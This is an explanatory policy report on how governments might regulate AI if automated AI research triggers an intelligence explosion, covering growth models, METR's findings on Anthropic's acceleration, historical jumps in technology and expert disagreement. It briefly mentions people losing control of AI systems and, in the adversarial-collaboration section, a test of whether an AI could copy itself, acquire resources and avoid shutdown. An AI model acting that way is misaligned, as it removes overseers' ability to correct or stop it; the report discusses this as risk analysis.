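# Regulating AI when its risks are disputed and progress may come in a sudden jump

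## What an intelligence explosion is, and what regulation needs to know about risk

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems speed up the research that produces new AI systems so much that years of advances take months or less. Some people who build the most capable systems think one could begin soon, while other specialists doubt it will ever happen.

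Lawmakers wrote rules for cars and medicines after crashes and poisonings, and they could assume that next year's cars would look much like this year's. Legislators, regulators and treaty negotiators have no such record to guide rules for an intelligence explosion. Experts disagree about how large the danger is, and AI capabilities could change several times while a single bill goes through parliament.

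### The feedback loop

The definition used here comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 paper whose 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They concede in a note that defining the term precisely "is tricky" and remains future work. This imprecision matters in law, because a statute that took effect "when an intelligence explosion begins" would leave a court to decide what counts as a year's worth of AI progress.

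In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over research tasks that people used to do, which in effect gives a company more researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which the company then uses for the next round of research. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI systems are at or near the highest current capability, employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of human researchers.

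Older technologies had loops of this kind too. Better chips, for example, power better chip-design tools. AI may differ because it could eventually replace an engineer rather than just help one, as a design tool does. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone. They do so because a developer can use improved software almost at once, whereas making new chips requires years of factory building.

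Several frictions slow this loop. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the balance between these frictions and the forces driving it. Economists summarise that balance in a number called the returns to research effort (r), which the next section covers.

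By late 2026 AI systems do a large part of the work of AI research, but by the companies' accounts people are still involved in all of it. Anthropic published self-reported figures with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development in August at the level where AI "leads" (it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was at full autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported success rates instead. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four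 hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Success rates in October varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Google reports only that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. A share of work and a success rate measure different things, so nobody can rank the companies on these numbers.

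### From Good's machine to the dispute over a sudden leap

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The modern version of his argument requires only systems that are good at AI research.

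Good's reasoning also doesn't show that each improvement will come sooner than the last. Even if a machine can design a better machine, further improvements may get harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, later framed this as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets when it uses its gains to improve itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes the most abrupt possibility, in which a system near human level acquires enormous computing power, tries out hundreds of alternative designs for its own decision-making and leaps to superintelligence.

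The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky in a 2008 online debate. He expected gains to spread across many projects, with no single system pulling far ahead. Others have since expected very fast but continuous change, in which every alarming system has a slightly less alarming predecessor. If one laboratory could leap ahead without warning, rules would have to be in force beforehand. If change is continuous, regulators can learn from earlier systems and perhaps from small accidents, though possibly only for a few months.

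### Fast, accelerating and discontinuous progress

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating fast progress and sudden progress as the same thing. For example, an imaginary measure of AI capability might stand at 100.

Under fast steady growth, the measure doubles every year, from 100 to 200, 400 and then 800. Because the growth rate stays constant, an official who knows it can predict three years ahead when the measure will reach 800.

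In an intelligence explosion, growth accelerates, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before, the second takes eight months, the third a little over five, and the seventh about one. A measure that starts at 100 reaches 12,800 in under three years, where steady growth would have needed seven. No step looks out of line with the one before it, even though the time to double falls from a year to a month.

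A jump, or discontinuous progress, breaks the trend. For example, the measure might double on schedule to 400 in the second year and then reach 3,200 in the third, instead of the expected 800. The old trend would have reached 3,200 two years later, so the jump equals two years of progress at the old rate. Growth may then return to one doubling a year. Either a jump or an explosion can therefore happen without the other.

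Real data rarely show so clearly whether progress is steady or accelerating. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

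METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and credited AI with perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

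Two years of progress in one year is an acceleration, but it is much slower than years of progress in months. The estimate is also uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that the 2023 to 2025 growth rate used for comparison may have been unusually low. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter themselves.

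In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single step up at one model, Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. A regulator who sees only released products could therefore mistake an acceleration for a one-off jump and relax.

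### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the best-known attempt to count jumps in the history of technology. The research group collected 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives, and measured how many years earlier each jump came than the previous rate of progress would predict. Suppose a technology improves by two units a year and last stood at 600 units. If a new device reaches 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so AI Impacts records a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counted discontinuities of more than ten years, called those of a hundred years or more "large", and reserved "robust" for cases where the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

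| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, of either size | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes all the large and robust jumps in the trends it studied to ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years of data.

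The researchers present the share of 12 trends in 38 as an upper bound, because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that perhaps 4 would prove large and robust on closer study, and thought even that might be too high.

The count also depends on which trend one expects to continue. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a leap of about 400 years if ships grow along a straight or exponential line. But naval ships of the period had been growing along an accelerating curve, and measured against that curve the leap was only 11 or 13 years. The same curve predicted ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, yet no larger ship appeared for about forty years. This is a reason to be wary of extrapolating an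 accelerating AI trend to the point where its curve becomes infinite.

Some jumps had causes that were visible beforehand. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one made the crossing, about four times faster than the best liner. Grace argues that someone who watched rocket speeds could likewise have foreseen the jump that missiles brought. The lesson for regulators is to track narrow capabilities that are improving but don't yet affect the headline record, as well as the record itself. Grace also noticed that sharp changes in growth rate tended to accompany jumps. Of the 15 trends with such changes, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation, but if it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

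The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. This is less reassuring than it seems because the ten-year threshold is high. On a trend that doubles every year, a ten-year jump means a result about a thousand times higher than expected. The two-year jump in the example above would not have counted, even though two years may be all the time a legislature has. A regulator also can't infer much from a low rate of jumps about the chance of a smooth acceleration.

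### What a shared risk assessment is for

Regulators need a shared risk assessment, which means that those who must act agree enough about what could go wrong, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. What could go wrong is the easiest of these to describe. Chan and colleagues describe dangers that arrive faster than society can adapt, people losing control of AI systems, and a state or company gaining so much power that courts, rivals and voters can no longer check it. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are and how soon they could happen.

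Regulators need an assessment of risk to justify their rules. If a rule imposes duties above some level of capability, they need a reason for choosing that level. If a rule costs money, they need a justification that survives challenge. American agencies have for decades had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and European Union law requires a measure to be proportionate to its aim. A government that asks a rival country to accept the same limits also has to convince it that the danger threatens both, or the rival will suspect a scheme to hold it back.

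Agreeing on how dangerous a model is does not settle whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so better access alone would not have settled the question.

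Conversely, people can agree on an action while disagreeing about the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting rule costs $50 million a year and would avert $100 billion of harm if an explosion began that year. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of an explosion exceeds 0.05%, so an official who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 30% should both vote for it. A halt that costs $20 billion and averts the same harm pays for itself only above 20%, so the two officials would disagree about it. They may even want the reporting rule for opposite reasons, one to catch an explosion early and the other to show that none is under way. Several measures in later sections depend on this kind of agreement, which is harder to find for more expensive measures.

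## Estimating how much time rule-makers would have

How much time a regulator has depends on how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research, and on how long a government needs to write a rule and put it into effect. The dates of past laws show how long governments take. Nobody has seen AI systems do research without people, so researchers estimate the speed of that research with growth models borrowed from economics.

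### A growth model of automated research

In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues model the case in which AI systems do all of the research. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software gets better. When β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to A every month, so A grows by a smaller percentage each month.

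A company that relies on people can't hire twice as many of them each time its software doubles in quality. With full automation it can do the equivalent. If new software needs half the computing power for the same work, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is c × A^(λ−β), which rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. When r is 1 the doublings keep an even pace, and when it is below 1 they take longer and longer.

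The values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the explosive range. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so in those subfields the data also fit a process that fades.

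Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long better software alone now takes to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

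A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, meaning that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) follows that convention in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Ord also uses the letter r for 1+λ−β. His r and Chan and colleagues' r exceed 1 under the same conditions and are almost equal for these estimates, but they differ in general, so values from the two papers aren't interchangeable.

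### An eighteen-month rule inside the model

Suppose a government starts drafting a rule on the day full automation begins, and the rule takes effect 18 months later. The illustrative arithmetic below is not from Chan and colleagues' paper, but it uses their difference of 0.39 and their first doubling of 4.5 months. On the steady path, every doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Month | Doublings, accelerating path | Doublings, steady path | Growth rate on the accelerating path, compared with its start |
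|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 times |
| 18 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 19 times |

By the time the rule takes effect, software has doubled about 11 times, compared with 4 at a steady pace. It is roughly 1,900 times better than when drafting began, while officials who trusted the steady trend would have expected it to be 16 times better. Nearly half of the doublings come in the last three months.

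A committee that asked for evidence at month 9, halfway through, would find software about 30% ahead of the steady trend, a difference that a noisy benchmark could hide. The growth rate is a clearer warning because it has almost doubled by then, but evaluators need results from several successive models to estimate it.

The model breaks down near month 19, when A becomes infinite, which can't happen to real software. The doublings get so short that infinitely many fit before that date. The eleventh, around month 18, would take nine days. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. The model's figures for the last few months are therefore much less reliable than those for the first year.

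The model also assumes that research is fully automated from the first day. In practice companies will hand over research in stages, so some acceleration will come before the model's starting point, and nobody may be able to identify the day full automation began. The model starts at today's pace of progress, but if a developer moved suddenly from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions, the pace would presumably jump at once. In that respect, the model may underestimate how fast progress would be.

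### What could slow the loop

Four frictions could keep real progress below the model's path: diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and processes that take time.

The model already accounts for diminishing returns through β, so evidence about diminishing returns is evidence about r. That evidence could make r look too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill's data come from a period when developers were also rapidly adding computing power, and some of the progress that looks like better ideas may have depended on that added power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. If the supply of chips stood still, r could therefore be lower than the historical record suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and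 including them would raise r. The count of researchers is also rough, because Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a subfield.

The history of other industries gives a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady growth, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required more and more research effort. In an intelligence explosion, AI software would have to supply that extra effort itself.

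Even millions of automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce computing power limits progress however many researchers there are.

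Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates conflict because computing power has become much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment near that size has become more expensive.

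Both figures are uncertain because they rest on only 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of how much computing power each company used for research. A press report put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge it could make the −0.10 badly wrong. If that estimate is right, though, a software-driven explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

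*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a case between these extremes, in which 1% more cognitive labour yields about 0.7% more research effort. It bases this on US National Science Foundation figures, in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. Applying this fairly ordinary assumption about research costs to Chan and colleagues' central estimate would cut the effective λ from 1.40 to 0.98, just below β, and progress would gradually slow instead of exploding. The adjustment may be unfair, because the 1.40 may already describe labour alone and AI companies may divide their budgets differently from other laboratories.

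Developers could get around a shortage of chips by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already do this in some cases, but that nobody knows how far it extends. Training data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now train models on the models' own attempts, which a computer can check quickly. This method suits AI research better than biology, where checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow from broad capabilities, since AI systems could rapidly get better at improving AI while their usefulness elsewhere grew more slowly. Regulators would then face very fast progress inside AI laboratories but have longer to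 prepare for some of its effects outside them.

Some tasks may resist automation. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work instantly and people still did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a growth model where better software both lets the same chips supply more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement each other, so a million copies of a system can't make up for a task that none of them can do. The outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks as well as on how cheap the copies become. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such tasks. They add that nobody has good data on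 which tasks will resist automation.

Some processes take a long time however many researchers a company has. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He shows that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite, as in dA/dt = A log(A). The usual economic models raise A to a fixed power, so in them all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. A regulator who sees clear acceleration therefore can't infer a date by which it will run out of control.

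The generation time greatly affects the 18-month example. The third doubling begins around month 8 and takes 2.6 months, which is already less than a large training run can take. If each doubling needed a new three-month run, software would double 5.4 times in 18 months instead of 11. With one-month runs, it would double 8.8 times. Developers can avoid some of these waits by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how far that can go.

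### Whether the acceleration has begun

People who disagree about whether the acceleration has begun often mean different things by "acceleration". Some mean only that AI is improving faster than it was. Others mean that AI systems are causing the speed-up, or that the feedback loop could now keep accelerating progress without more people or chips.

The best evidence for faster improvement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Besides the benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae.

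The benchmark result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

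Anthropic's own estimates were lower. According to Mowshowitz, the company's September system card for Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which left open whether the pace had doubled. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An official who relied on that report would have thought there was more time than METR's evidence suggested. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding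 up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and that he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

It is harder to say how much of the speed-up comes from AI. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers get twice as much done may not progress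 twice as fast, because its experiments still take computing power and time.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can sustain itself. In their basic model, better software makes new ideas harder or easier to find, and it makes AI systems better at research. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the two elasticities add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and chips. Chan and colleagues' condition that λ exceed β is the special case in which AI does all the research.

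To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%. The calculation is rough and relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

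This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI still adds speed when the loop is below the threshold, and the pace can double while the company also gains chips and staff. The two cases would look different if the supply of chips and people stopped growing, since progress would then slow down below the threshold but keep accelerating above it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

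### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, with no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, came out 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating. They added rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Enforcement of those duties was due to start a year later.

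The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices had another year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after it was proposed and six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the act itself was proposed.

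Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could change a great deal in the 39 months between a proposal and its entry into force. If software improved steadily, doubling every 4.5 months, it would be about 400 times better by the end of that period.

California moved much faster with SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, just under twelve months after its introduction. Wiener added its main transparency duties only in July, about six months before they took effect. But California had already debated much of the substance in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the process took almost 23 months.

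If a state began at month 9 of the worked example, when the two paths were just starting to separate, and took twelve months, it would finish in month 21. By then the pace would have passed ten times its starting level and the model would have broken down. A state with a bill already under discussion might need only six more months, finishing in month 15, when progress would be almost five times faster than at the start.

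### Planning for a range of speeds

An official who plans around one forecast can be wrong by a year or more. The next table repeats the 18-month calculation for several values of r, with β held at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Like the earlier example, the table is an illustration, not a result from Chan and colleagues. The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and 0.7 represents a loop that fades.

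| r | Doublings by month 9 | Doublings by month 18 | Month when the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.1 | Never |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Never |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 31 |
| 1.39 | 2.4 | 10.9 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 4.3 | Model breaks down in month 10 | 9 |

Someone who planned only for the 17 months in the fourth row would be ready 14 months early if r were 1.2, and eight months late if it were 1.9. All the rows except the last look much the same at month 9, so waiting nine months for better data might rule out the fastest case without showing which of the others is true.

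The table is more useful for testing the steps of a rule than for picking a date. A government can list how long it needs to pass a statute, hire specialists, write a technical standard and issue an order, then compare each time with the rows. An order that takes two weeks can wait for evidence in most rows. A statute that takes twelve months is too slow in the fastest row if work starts only once AI research is fully automated, so a government that wants protection in that case has to pass it beforehand. Officials can make these comparisons without deciding which row is most likely, although the likelihood does affect how much money to spend on preparing for the fastest one.

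The rows should be revised as evidence comes in. If developers disclosed how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, economists could narrow the range for r. A reliable measurement of the shortest possible training cycle would show where the fast rows have to flatten out. Officials also need a range of starting dates. For illustration, if full automation came in mid-2028 and r was 1.39, the tenfold pace would arrive around the end of 2029. A law proposed at the end of 2026 would take effect about six months before full automation if it moved as fast as SB 53. At the speed of the EU's AI Act, it would enter into force in the spring of 2030.

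## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Two experts who both call the risk "high" may be thinking of different events, and experts who agree on all the measurements may still want different rules. An official choosing among the speeds in the last section needs to know what each expert means and the reasons for their answer. Better data will settle some of these disagreements but is irrelevant to others.

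### Taking a disagreement apart

Experts who seem to disagree may be forecasting different things, so it helps to check that first. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people mean by AI "timelines", ranging from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for what AI can do and what people use it for. He sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually do half of them within ten years of that point. Two people who share his view could therefore answer "2034" and "2044" because they are forecasting different events.

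Experts who have the same event in mind may still disagree about facts, such as how many hours AI saves Anthropic's researchers. They may also disagree about how progress works. One may believe that a shortage of chips will stop automated research from accelerating, while another expects researchers to get around it.

People also differ in how much evidence they need before giving up a default expectation. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, changed his views substantially after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, replied that anyone should have expected that finding. A more precise measurement wouldn't resolve their disagreement about how much the finding should change anyone's mind.

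When a rule has drawbacks, experts' views of it depend partly on their values. A researcher who thinks mainly about the diseases AI might cure will accept more risk than one who thinks mainly about humans losing self-government, even if both estimate the danger to be the same. Experts also have financial interests. Companies raise money on the promise of powerful AI, some safety organisations raise money on the fear of it, and sceptics sell books. These interests don't make a claim false, but officials can use them to decide which claims to check against independent data.

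### Twenty-five researchers on automated research

Two earlier interview studies of AI research automation covered eight and five researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

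Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automation would make every other AI danger worse by speeding it up, and in 17 they feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

The researchers disagreed more about how AI would get there. Those at companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements from today's coding tools, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea beforehand. Fifteen participants, including sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder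 for AI.

This divide has several possible explanations. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for companies, and that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Interviews can't establish whether the company researchers are better informed or are a self-selected group with money at stake.

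Almost all participants favoured transparency, but they were split on red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed limits, so many of the others may want both.

The numbers are rough. The sample was not random, and people uninterested in the subject had little reason to accept an invitation. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' positions for the main charts. The results also seem to depend on how answers are counted. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal or government use. But in the detailed results, only half of the 20 participants with clear answers expected companies to keep such systems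 internal.

The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. They are more useful as a record of reasons than as a poll. In 22 of them, researchers discussed what they would expect to see, or what would change their minds. Eight mentioned coding ability and five mentioned working demonstrations, such as an AI system training another model by itself. One wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. An official can hold experts to answers like these more easily than to a general statement of concern or doubt.

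### What happened when sceptics and worriers argued

The Forecasting Research Institute found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people with opposing views about the risks of AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would settle their disagreement. The worried participants were all specialists in the field. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

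The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, although they had argued at length and understood each other's positions.

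The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and estimated how much each answer would change their forecasts. A leading candidate was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that the answer to even one of the best questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

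An example with invented numbers helps explain why the figure is so low. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% would move to 30% if some event happened and to 10% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 2% would move to 4% or to zero. Their gap would be 26 points if the event happened and 10 otherwise. If both think the event has an even chance, the average is 18 points, the same gap they started with. Evidence will narrow the gap on average only if they disagree beforehand about how likely the event is, and the two groups in the study had fairly similar expectations up to 2030. They disagreed about what would happen after 2030, and about who carried the burden of proof.

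The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) also highlights this result. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters to regulators because a danger that could arrive within ten years may need a law now, while one several centuries away calls for research and patience.

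Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the results don't show how common either view is. The institute's newer panel gives a better idea of that. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked the panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

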